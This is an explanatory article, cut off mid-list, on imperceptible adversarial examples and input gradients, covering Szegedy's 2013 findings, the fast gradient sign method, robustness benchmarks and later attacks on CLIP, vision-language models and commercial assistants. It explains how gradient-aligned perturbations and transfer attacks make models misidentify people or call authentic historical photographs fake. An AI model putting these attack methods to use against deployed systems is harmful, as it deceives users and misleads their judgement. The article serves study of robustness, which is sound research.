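# Imperceptible adversarial examples and large input gradients

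## What are an input gradient, an invisible perturbation and reliance?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "school bus". The best ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network's answers match the labels on a set of example pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that changes too small for people to notice could make good classifiers fail. The difference between the altered picture and the original is called the perturbation.

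Such small changes work because a network's output is steep in certain directions, so a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output. The input gradient measures this steepness and consists of the derivatives of the output with respect to the input pixels. Many researchers also plot it as a map of the parts of a picture that the model relies on. It is hard to tell whether a large gradient is good evidence of reliance, and asking the question precisely requires some definitions.

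### Pictures as lists of numbers

A greyscale pixel is one number and a colour pixel is three, for red, green and blue. Image files store each number on a scale from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A whole picture is then a list, or vector, of d values. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs in ten classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes d 3,072. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet and its thousand classes, has 150,528 values. (In what follows, "pixel" often means just one of these d values.)

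The classifier is a function of that vector. It first computes the logits, one raw score for each class. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Training also uses the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. This is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

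### The input gradient, worked by hand

The input gradient is a list of d derivatives, one for each pixel. Each is the rate at which some chosen output changes when that pixel alone goes up. Take a toy picture with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a linear classifier with two classes:

- cat logit = 3x₁ + x₂
- dog logit = x₁ + 2x₂

For the picture (0.6, 0.4) the logits are 2.2 and 1.4, and softmax converts them to 69% cat and 31% dog. The gradient of the cat logit is its pair of weights, (3, 1), so adding 0.01 to the first pixel raises the cat logit by 0.03.

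The loss gradient is different because the loss depends on both logits. If the correct label is cat, the chain rule gives the loss gradient as the dog probability times the difference between the dog and cat logit gradients: 0.31 × [(1, 2) − (3, 1)], or about (−0.62, 0.31). Brightening the second pixel raises the cat logit, but it also raises the loss, because the dog logit rises twice as fast. So brightening a pixel can help the correct answer according to one gradient and hurt it according to the other.

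The two gradients can also differ in size. At the picture (1, 0), the classifier is more confident and gives cat a probability of 88%. The loss gradient shrinks to about (−0.24, 0.12), while the gradient of the cat logit is still (3, 1).

Papers use both kinds and often call either one simply the "gradient". Attacks mostly follow the loss gradient, as does the method that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced. Maps of what a model relies on more often use the gradient of a logit. A real network is not linear, so its gradient changes from picture to picture and can't be read directly from the weights. Computing it still takes little compute, because backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, gives all d derivatives in one backward pass.

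### How big is a perturbation?

A perturbation also has d entries, and a norm reduces them to a single size. The three norms that matter here are the L1 norm, which is the sum of the entries' absolute values, the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary length), and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value. For the perturbation (0.03, −0.01), these are 0.04, about 0.032, and 0.03. The same formulas apply to gradients, and the result is called the gradient norm. The first loss gradient above has an L1 norm of 0.93.

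The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest perturbation an attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. Most work uses L-infinity. Under this norm, a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value move by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 3% of the full scale, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A budget of 4/255 allows a shift of about 1.6%, which keeps the same value between 116 and 124.

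An L-infinity limit still allows every pixel value to change by the full amount at once. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture change by 8/255, the L-infinity norm of the perturbation is only 0.031, but its L2 norm is about 1.74 and its L1 norm about 96, so a limit on perturbation size means little unless the norm is given.

The perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set them in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack. They took the thresholds from earlier papers, on the understanding that a perturbation within the limit should leave the true label unchanged.

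### Can people see it?

The norm of a perturbation is an imperfect proxy for whether people can see it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a photograph turned or shifted very slightly, which looks the same to a person even though nearly every pixel value changes and its distance from the original is large. Conversely, a perturbation with a small norm can erase an edge that people need.

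People can often notice perturbations within the standard budgets. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 online participants 50 bird photographs each and asked whether each photograph had a perturbation. Participants did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but they spotted the perturbation more often than not from 4/255 upwards, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Perturbations were harder to notice in a smaller test reported in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025). When 26 volunteers compared original and altered face photographs side by side, they performed at chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. The two results don't contradict each other, because the attacks, pictures and questions differed, but they show that a perturbation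 of 8/255 can't be assumed to be invisible.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still recognise the object in an attacked picture, rather than whether they noticed noise. Of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the team's most resistant network got 2,629 wrong under attack at 8/255. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label these pictures. On that evidence, the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label, and some had turned into convincing pictures of the wrong class. The panel was very small, and so were the pictures. The attack was also aimed at a robust network, and earlier work had found that such attacks fool people more readily than attacks on ordinary networks. Still, the result shows that a small L-infinity norm does not guarantee that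 the picture looks the same.

Perturbations might also sway human judgement without anyone noticing. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. The team had perturbed one copy to push networks towards, say, "cat", and the other to push them towards "truck". The photograph showed neither. Participants had to choose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck.

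At the smallest budget, people picked the copy that the perturbation favoured in 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable increase over the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network not used to make the perturbations made the favoured choice 85.3% of the time. When people classified a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even at 16/255.

So these perturbations bias human vision in the same direction as the network's, but only very weakly. "Invisible" is best taken here to mean too small to change what a person thinks the picture shows.

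### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the main defence. It attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated this as two nested problems in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The inner one looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss, usually by taking several small steps up the loss gradient and trimming the result back to the budget after each step. The outer one adjusts the weights to minimise that worst-case loss. A network trained this way, or by any other method meant to resist perturbations within a stated budget, is called a robust model, and one trained on ordinary data alone is called a standard model.

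Robust accuracy measures how well the defence works. Ideally it would be the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 models from their leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. For ImageNet, at 4/255, the figures were 78.80% and 62.12%.

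### Where natural images lie

An image made of 784 random pixel values looks like static and is practically never a digit. Natural images occupy a very thin region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. Moving along the manifold changes an image in the ways real images vary, such as making a handwritten 1 lean further or thickening its stroke. An off-manifold direction is one in which natural images hardly vary, such as a faint checkerboard spread over every pixel. For MNIST's images of the digit 1, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) puts the number of independent ways of varying at between 8 and 11. That number is uncertain, because the eight estimation methods in the survey gave answers from about 8 to about 85. Describing the data as a single manifold is also a simplification. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in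 Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence that different classes lie on separate manifolds, each with its own dimension. Even with these caveats, real images vary in far fewer directions than there are pixels.

### Saliency maps, sensitivity and reliance

In December 2013, the same month as Szegedy and colleagues' paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the input gradient for a quite different purpose, to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a given class. The method computes the derivative of that class's logit with respect to every pixel value, drops the signs, and keeps the largest of the three colour values at each position. The result, drawn as a picture in which brighter means larger, is called a saliency map or gradient map.

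Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model like the toy classifier above, where they argued that the size of a pixel's weight defines how important the pixel is to the class. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one picture, and the weights of that function are the input gradient. The maps therefore rest on the assumption that pixels with larger gradients are more important. Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted large derivatives as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most, and they expected those pixels to lie on the object.

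The maps were accurate enough to be useful for locating objects. The group used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 ImageNet competition, with a network trained only on class labels. With five guesses allowed per picture, the method failed on 46.4% of the test set, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object positions.

"Important" can refer to two different properties, sensitivity and reliance. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if an input value changed slightly. Reliance is how much a model's answers on real inputs depend on the information a feature carries. A feature can be anything in the picture, from the brightness of one pixel to the water behind a boat.

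In a photograph of a boat on water, a model's sensitivity to one water pixel is how much the "boat" logit would change, per unit of brightness, if that pixel became slightly brighter. Computing this requires the model, one photograph and a derivative. The model's reliance on the water concerns whether it would still answer "boat" across many real photographs of boats if the water no longer provided any information about the label. Measuring this requires a collection of real photographs and a way to remove the information in the water without changing the boat.

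## What did Szegedy and colleagues find in 2013, and does it still hold?

In 2013 most researchers took it for granted that a classifier which did well on new pictures would also give the same answer to two pictures that nobody could tell apart. Szegedy and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for deep networks. Whichever correctly classified picture they started from, they could find a very similar one that the network got wrong. (Their paper also argued that single units inside a network are no more meaningful than random combinations of units, which is a separate result.)

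Earlier in 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues had already used gradients to get malicious PDF files and altered digits past several kinds of classifier. But their aim was evasion, and they did not require the changes to be invisible.

### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues started with a picture x and a wrong label l, and looked for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

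- minimise ‖r‖₂, the L2 norm of the perturbation,
- while the classifier's answer for x + r is l,
- and every pixel value of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

We can solve this by hand for the two-pixel toy classifier introduced earlier. It labels the picture (0.6, 0.4) "cat" because the cat logit is 0.8 higher than the dog logit. This difference equals 2x₁ − x₂, so the shortest perturbation that removes it points in the direction (−2, 1). That perturbation is (−0.32, 0.16), with length 0.36, and it brings both logits to 1.4. A slightly longer one changes the label to "dog".

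Deep networks have no such formula, so the team replaced the strict requirement on the label with a penalty. They minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is small when the network gives a high score to the wrong label l. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the change is penalised. If c is too high, the best perturbation is too small to change the label, and if c is too low, the perturbation changes the label but is larger than it needs to be. The team used a line search to find the value of c at which the label only just changes. The paper describes this as finding the minimum c, but in the printed formula c multiplies the size of the change, so the smallest change comes from the largest c that still works. For each value of c, the team ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and keeps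 every pixel value in range.

This procedure would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A network's loss isn't convex, so the search may have missed smaller perturbations, and the distances in the paper are upper bounds on the minimum.

Researchers still use the same minimisation problem to measure robustness, but they usually accept any wrong label instead of a chosen one. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) estimated the smallest successful perturbation for each test picture, then plotted the share of pictures still classified correctly at each perturbation budget. With the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking when the team varied the budget.

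### How small were the changes?

Szegedy and colleagues' best-known result concerns AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They altered pictures that AlexNet had classified correctly until it labelled every one "ostrich". They picked the published examples at random and magnified the differences tenfold to make them visible in print. The distortion (the root-mean-square change per pixel value) averaged 0.0065 over 64 pictures on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

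The search also worked on QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights trained on roughly 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. The team trained a car detector on top of it and found perturbations that made the detector miss cars.

For MNIST, they measured how much distortion it took, on average, to make a model misclassify every training digit:

| Model | Error on unaltered test digits | Average minimum distortion |
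|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights, and an autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. The plain linear classifier in the first row failed under changes about as small as those that defeated the networks with hidden layers, so the problem does not require depth. Goodfellow and colleagues later attributed the problem to linear behaviour. Stronger weight decay made the linear models harder to fool, but the most resistant one misclassified a fifth of ordinary digits.

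The digits needed roughly ten times as much distortion as the AlexNet photographs. A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 steps out of 255. People can probably see that as faint grey marks on a black background, though the digit is still easy to read, so "imperceptible" describes the ostrich pictures better than the digits.

Random noise caused far fewer errors than much smaller adversarial changes, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. The team added Gaussian noise, meaning independent random amounts drawn from a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, yet 51% still received the correct label. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size left none correct. For the network with two layers of 100 units, noise of 0.1 caused no errors on the training digits and noise of 0.3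 caused 5%, while an adversarial distortion averaging 0.058 caused 100%.

### Do the same pictures fool other networks?

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether a perturbation made for one network exploits only an accident of that network's training. They split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first network, on the second half. Then they perturbed test digits to fool the first network and gave the perturbed digits to the other two.

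| Change to the test digits | Errors: different layer sizes, same half | Errors: same layer sizes, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distortion for the first network (0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbations amplified to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Minimum-distortion perturbations transferred weakly to the network with entirely different training data, causing 5.9% errors, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. This isn't surprising, because a minimal perturbation only just moves the picture across the first network's boundary, and the other network's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place. Amplified perturbations, which go further in the same direction, are better evidence of transfer. They caused 43% errors, while noise of that size caused 2.7%. The other pairs of networks trained on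 different halves of the data had error rates between 22% and 50%.

Transfer among the six models in the earlier table was less consistent. Perturbations made for the linear model with weak weight decay caused error rates of only 2% and 3.9% in the two networks with hidden layers. They caused a 22.7% error rate in the linear model with extreme weight decay, but that model already misclassified 21.2% of unaltered training digits. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal", which is a fair summary of the amplified results. All of these transfer tests used small, non-convolutional models on handwritten digits, so in 2013 it was a guess that perturbations would also transfer between large networks trained on photographs.

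The team also tried an early form of adversarial training. They mixed a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. The test error of a network with two layers of 100 units fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the pixels. These error rates are for ordinary digits, so they don't measure resistance to new attacks.

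### How far can AlexNet stretch a small change?

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a difference between two inputs. If the inputs to a layer differ by r, its outputs differ by at most L‖r‖, where L is the layer's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a bound for those layers combined.

Most of AlexNet's layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add a constant and set any negative result to zero. Adding a constant and zeroing negatives never enlarge the difference between two inputs, so L is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, does not enlarge differences either.

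For the five convolutional layers, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. For the three fully connected layers that follow, they were 3.12, 4 and 4. The paper lists these values without multiplying them, but the arithmetic is short:

- convolutional layers: 2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 ≈ 15,900
- fully connected layers: 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 50
- all eight together: about 790,000

This product leaves out the separate bound for AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers. Taken at face value, the product would allow a perturbation of length 0.001 to move the network's final outputs by almost 800.

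The product is only an upper bound and can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer can stretch a difference by a factor of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, yet together they leave every input unchanged. In a real network, too, the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds "do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples". Small bounds would guarantee that no small change to the input could alter the outputs much, so the team suggested penalising large bounds during training.

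A Lipschitz bound also differs from an input gradient, which measures steepness at one image rather than limiting it across all possible inputs. No logit gradient can be larger than the bound for the whole network, but the gradients at real photographs may be far smaller. The team used gradients to find their perturbations, but did not report how large those gradients were or argue that their size explains the failures. That explanation came later. The 2013 paper is therefore evidence that small changes can have large effects and that AlexNet's layers don't rule this out.

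### Rare pockets near every picture

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that networks can do so well on test pictures and still have adversarial examples because these examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability. In their account, a test set almost never contains an adversarial example, but the pockets are dense and so lie close to virtually every test picture. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie as close as you like to every real number, even though a real number picked at random from an interval is practically never rational. They added that they did not understand how often adversarial examples occur.

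The noise results fit the first half of the guess, since random changes seldom produce an adversarial example. But the comparison with fractions can't be literally right. A network's logits change continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong class has a clear lead for one picture, it also leads for every picture close enough to it. Each such adversarial example is therefore surrounded by pictures that the network also misclassifies, whereas every fraction has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

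More recent measurements also suggest that "pockets" is the wrong description. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned to a single class with more than 90% confidence. The images varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and the researchers concluded that each class's region fills nearly all of image space. This suggests wide regions that come near every image rather than scattered pockets, though it does not settle how common adversarial examples are, because a region can extend in every direction and still have a small volume.

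### Do current models still fail?

Ordinary training still offers essentially no protection against adversarial examples. The bottom entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is an undefended WideResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network. It classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 0.0% when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

People can often notice changes of 8/255, so failures at smaller budgets are better evidence that imperceptible changes can fool a model. There is good evidence of such failures in CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions instead of a fixed list of classes, and it classifies a picture by finding the closest match among short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured CLIP's accuracy on 16 collections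 of pictures, covering everyday objects, fine distinctions such as breeds of pet, scenes, and specialised material such as satellite images. Without a defence, average accuracy fell from 63.6% to about 1% at a budget of 1/255, a size that participants in Redgrave and Czajka's study were poor at spotting. At 4/255, it was 0.0% in all four groups of collections.

A larger version of CLIP did no better. Its accuracy on the fine-grained collections fell from 84.2% to 0.3% at 1/255. But Gaussian noise hardly changed CLIP's internal representation of a picture even at 4/255, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found with digits. CLIP's confidence doesn't reveal the attack either. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that perturbations often make CLIP more certain of its answers while making those answers worse.

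Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in text. Some of them, such as LLaVA, use CLIP to process the picture. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 with full access to their weights, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The limit on the change to each pixel value ranged from 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5 to 1.3 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving a picture would alter the smallest of these changes. The attacks degraded the models' descriptions of the pictures, most for Qwen2.5-VL and least for Gemma-3.

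Attackers can't see the weights of most commercial models, so transfer is important again. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, made perturbations on public models and tried them on commercial systems, mostly at 8/255. In one test they altered photographs of ten public figures to make each person pass for each of the other nine, giving 90 pictures. Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases. They named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54% of cases. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not in this test because they decline to identify people.

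Another test used eight altered photographs of well-documented historical events. When asked whether the photographs were authentic, GPT 5.4 called them fake in 67.5% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%, and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%. Eight photographs are too few to rank the models carefully, but they are enough to show that the attack works on all of them.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attentive users could detect some of their perturbations, particularly in high-resolution pictures. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, and the team raised the perturbation budget to 32/255 for photographs of medicine boxes. The evidence on commercial systems therefore mostly concerns small changes that may be visible.

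Newer commercial models have failed in the same way. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants. These examples are illustrations, so they show that these models can fail this way but not how often they do.

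## How does a change too small to see add up to a different answer?

Changing one pixel value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 has almost no effect on a network's output. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the output the same way. Random noise of the same size pushes the output up at some pixels and down at others, so most of its effect cancels. We can calculate both effects from the input gradient.

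### The worst perturbation within a budget

Let g be the loss gradient at a picture x, and let δ be a perturbation. If δ is small, the loss is close to linear around x, and each pixel value contributes its own derivative times its own change:

loss(x + δ) − loss(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The sum on the right is the dot product of the gradient and the perturbation. The attacker wants to make it as large as possible without exceeding the budget ε. The best perturbation depends on the norm:

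- **L-infinity:** Each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, so each pixel value contributes ε|gᵢ|. The total is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.
- **L2:** The dot product equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is largest, at 1, when δ points along the gradient. The total is ε times the L2 norm of the gradient.
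- **L1:** The budget caps the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker spends all of it on the pixel value with the steepest derivative. The total is ε times the largest |gᵢ|, which is the L-infinity norm of the gradient.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that a perturbation with an Lp norm of at most ε can raise the loss by at most about ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other.

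We can check this on the two-pixel toy classifier, whose loss gradient at the picture (0.6, 0.4) is about (−0.62, 0.31). For an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the best perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.093. The actual rise, computed at the new picture (0.5, 0.5), is 0.103. For an L2 budget of 0.1, the best perturbation is (−0.089, 0.045) and the predicted rise is 0.069. For an L1 budget of 0.1, the best perturbation is (−0.1, 0) and the predicted rise is 0.062.

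### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the L-infinity solution into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the loss gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction:

x + ε · sign(g)

This method needs a single backward pass, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' search ran an optimiser many times for each picture. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more than the one this method finds. One such classifier had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised it to 99% at a budget of 0.25.

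The attack also worked on networks with hidden layers:

| Model and data | Budget | Errors under attack | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

(Each hidden unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't directly comparable with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale.)

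A budget of 0.25 lets the attack change each pixel by 64 steps out of 255, which is easy to see. The team defended this budget by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. Their evidence that an invisible change can also cause an error was an ImageNet photograph. GoogLeNet, a much larger network, misclassified it after the attack changed each value by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record.

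Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude attack works because networks are too linear. Many networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Designers favour such nearly linear parts because they make training easier. When the team moved an image of a digit steadily along the attack direction, the network's ten logits changed in nearly straight segments, and its answers stayed wrong over a wide range of distances. That wide range is further evidence against the "pockets" proposed by Szegedy and colleagues.

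The team also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear and is confident only near patterns it has learned. It still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

Linearity might also explain why perturbations transfer between models. If different models learn similar weights for the same task, a perturbation that lines up with one set of weights will roughly line up with the others. One test used digits perturbed to fool a maxout network. When a linear softmax classifier also got such a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a nonlinear RBF network. The difference fits the linear explanation, though that explanation leaves many shared mistakes unexplained.

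### Aligned changes add up, random ones cancel

Suppose the gradient of the correct class's logit lead over its closest rival has d entries, each of size 1/√d, with mixed signs. The gradient's L2 norm is then exactly 1, whatever the number of pixels. The attacker may change each input value by ε = 1/255.

For the 224-by-224 photograph, √d is about 388 and each gradient entry is about 0.0026. Changing one value by one step moves the lead by 0.00001. If all 150,528 values change by one step in the direction that reduces the lead, it falls by √d/255, or about 1.5. With two classes, a lead of 1.5 corresponds to 82% confidence, so these changes are enough to overturn a fairly confident answer.

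If a coin toss sets the sign of each change, about half the changes raise the lead and the rest lower it. The number that raise it typically differs from half, 75,264, by about 194, so about 388 changes don't cancel. Together they move the lead by about 0.004.

| | Photograph, d = 150,528 | MNIST digit, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each gradient entry | 0.0026 | 0.036 |
| Change in the lead, signs aligned | 1.5 | 0.11 |
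| Typical change, random signs | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Ratio, equal to √d | 388 | 28 |

Random noise has the same small effect at both sizes, while the aligned perturbation is about 14 times as effective on the larger picture.

A perturbation does not have to match the gradient's sign at every input value. If 60% of the 150,528 signs match, the lead still moves by 0.3, which is 77 times as much as it typically moves under random noise. If only 51% match, it moves by 0.03. Many different perturbations can therefore succeed if they agree with the gradient slightly more often than chance and the budget is large enough.

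By the same arithmetic, training on noisy pictures should be a poor defence, because random noise rarely lines up closely with the gradient. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that maxout networks trained with random changes of up to 0.25 to each pixel value still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise. The error rate without noise was 89.4%, so the noise brought no real improvement. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method cut the error rate to 17.9%.

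Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, noise in a random direction must typically be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. The same holds for a nonlinear classifier if the boundary between classes is flat enough near the picture. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that networks tolerate noise much larger than the perturbations that fool them.

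### In what sense is the gradient concentrated?

A gradient can be spread over many pixels even though it is a single direction in input space. In the linear approximation, the lead in the example changes fastest along the gradient and doesn't change at all along the 150,527 independent directions perpendicular to it. A network with 1,000 classes has 999 rivals to the correct class, each with its own steepest direction, but together those directions span at most 999 of the 150,528 dimensions.

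The example's gradient is spread as evenly as possible across the pixels, with no entry larger than 0.0026. A map of the gradient would be a uniform grey and would not show that one invisible change to the picture is enough to change the answer.

If a gradient with the same L2 norm of 1 were all on one pixel value, moving every value by 1/255 would change the lead by at most 0.004 instead of 1.5. Dense, invisible attacks are therefore most effective when the gradient is spread over many pixels.

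Sparse attacks change few pixel values but may change each of them a lot, so they work best when a few gradient entries are large. Changing one value by half the scale moves the lead by 0.5 with the single-pixel gradient, but by only 0.0013 with the evenly spread gradient. To match the dense attack's 1.5 with the evenly spread gradient, a sparse attack would have to change about 590 values by the full range from 0 to 1. Those are less than 0.4% of the values, but the total absolute change is the same as when every value moves by one step. The altered pixels could show up as specks, and the linear estimate is much less reliable for such large changes.

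An attacker can also succeed using only a small share of the possible directions. Fawzi and colleagues analysed attacks restricted to m independent random directions in a d-dimensional input space. The smallest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one, so an attacker limited to 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long. They tested this formula on four networks with 1,000 pictures each. Even with as few as 1% of the directions, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of the prediction, which suggests the networks' boundaries are fairly flat at that scale.

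In one demonstration, the team built a perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network gave a different answer.

### Does the effect grow with the number of pixels?

By Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, the change in output should grow in direct proportion to the number of inputs. Consider one linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the unit's output by εmn. If m stays fixed, doubling the number of inputs doubles the change.

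Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m, the typical weight size, is smaller for neurons with more inputs, because designers scale a network's random weights this way before training. Suppose a neuron adds up d inputs of typical size 1, each multiplied by a random weight. To keep its output at a typical size of 1, the weights need a variance of 1/d, and so a typical size of 1/√d. An aligned perturbation then changes the output by ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. By this argument, the change grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

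The team proved the same for deep networks, under these assumptions about the network before training:

- Each hidden neuron feeds a ReLU that lets about half of its inputs through, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from a pixel to the output passes through the same layer twice.
- The weights are random with mean zero, and their variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. This is a standard recipe, known as He initialisation.
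- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights at the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every pixel value has the same pattern of connections to the output.

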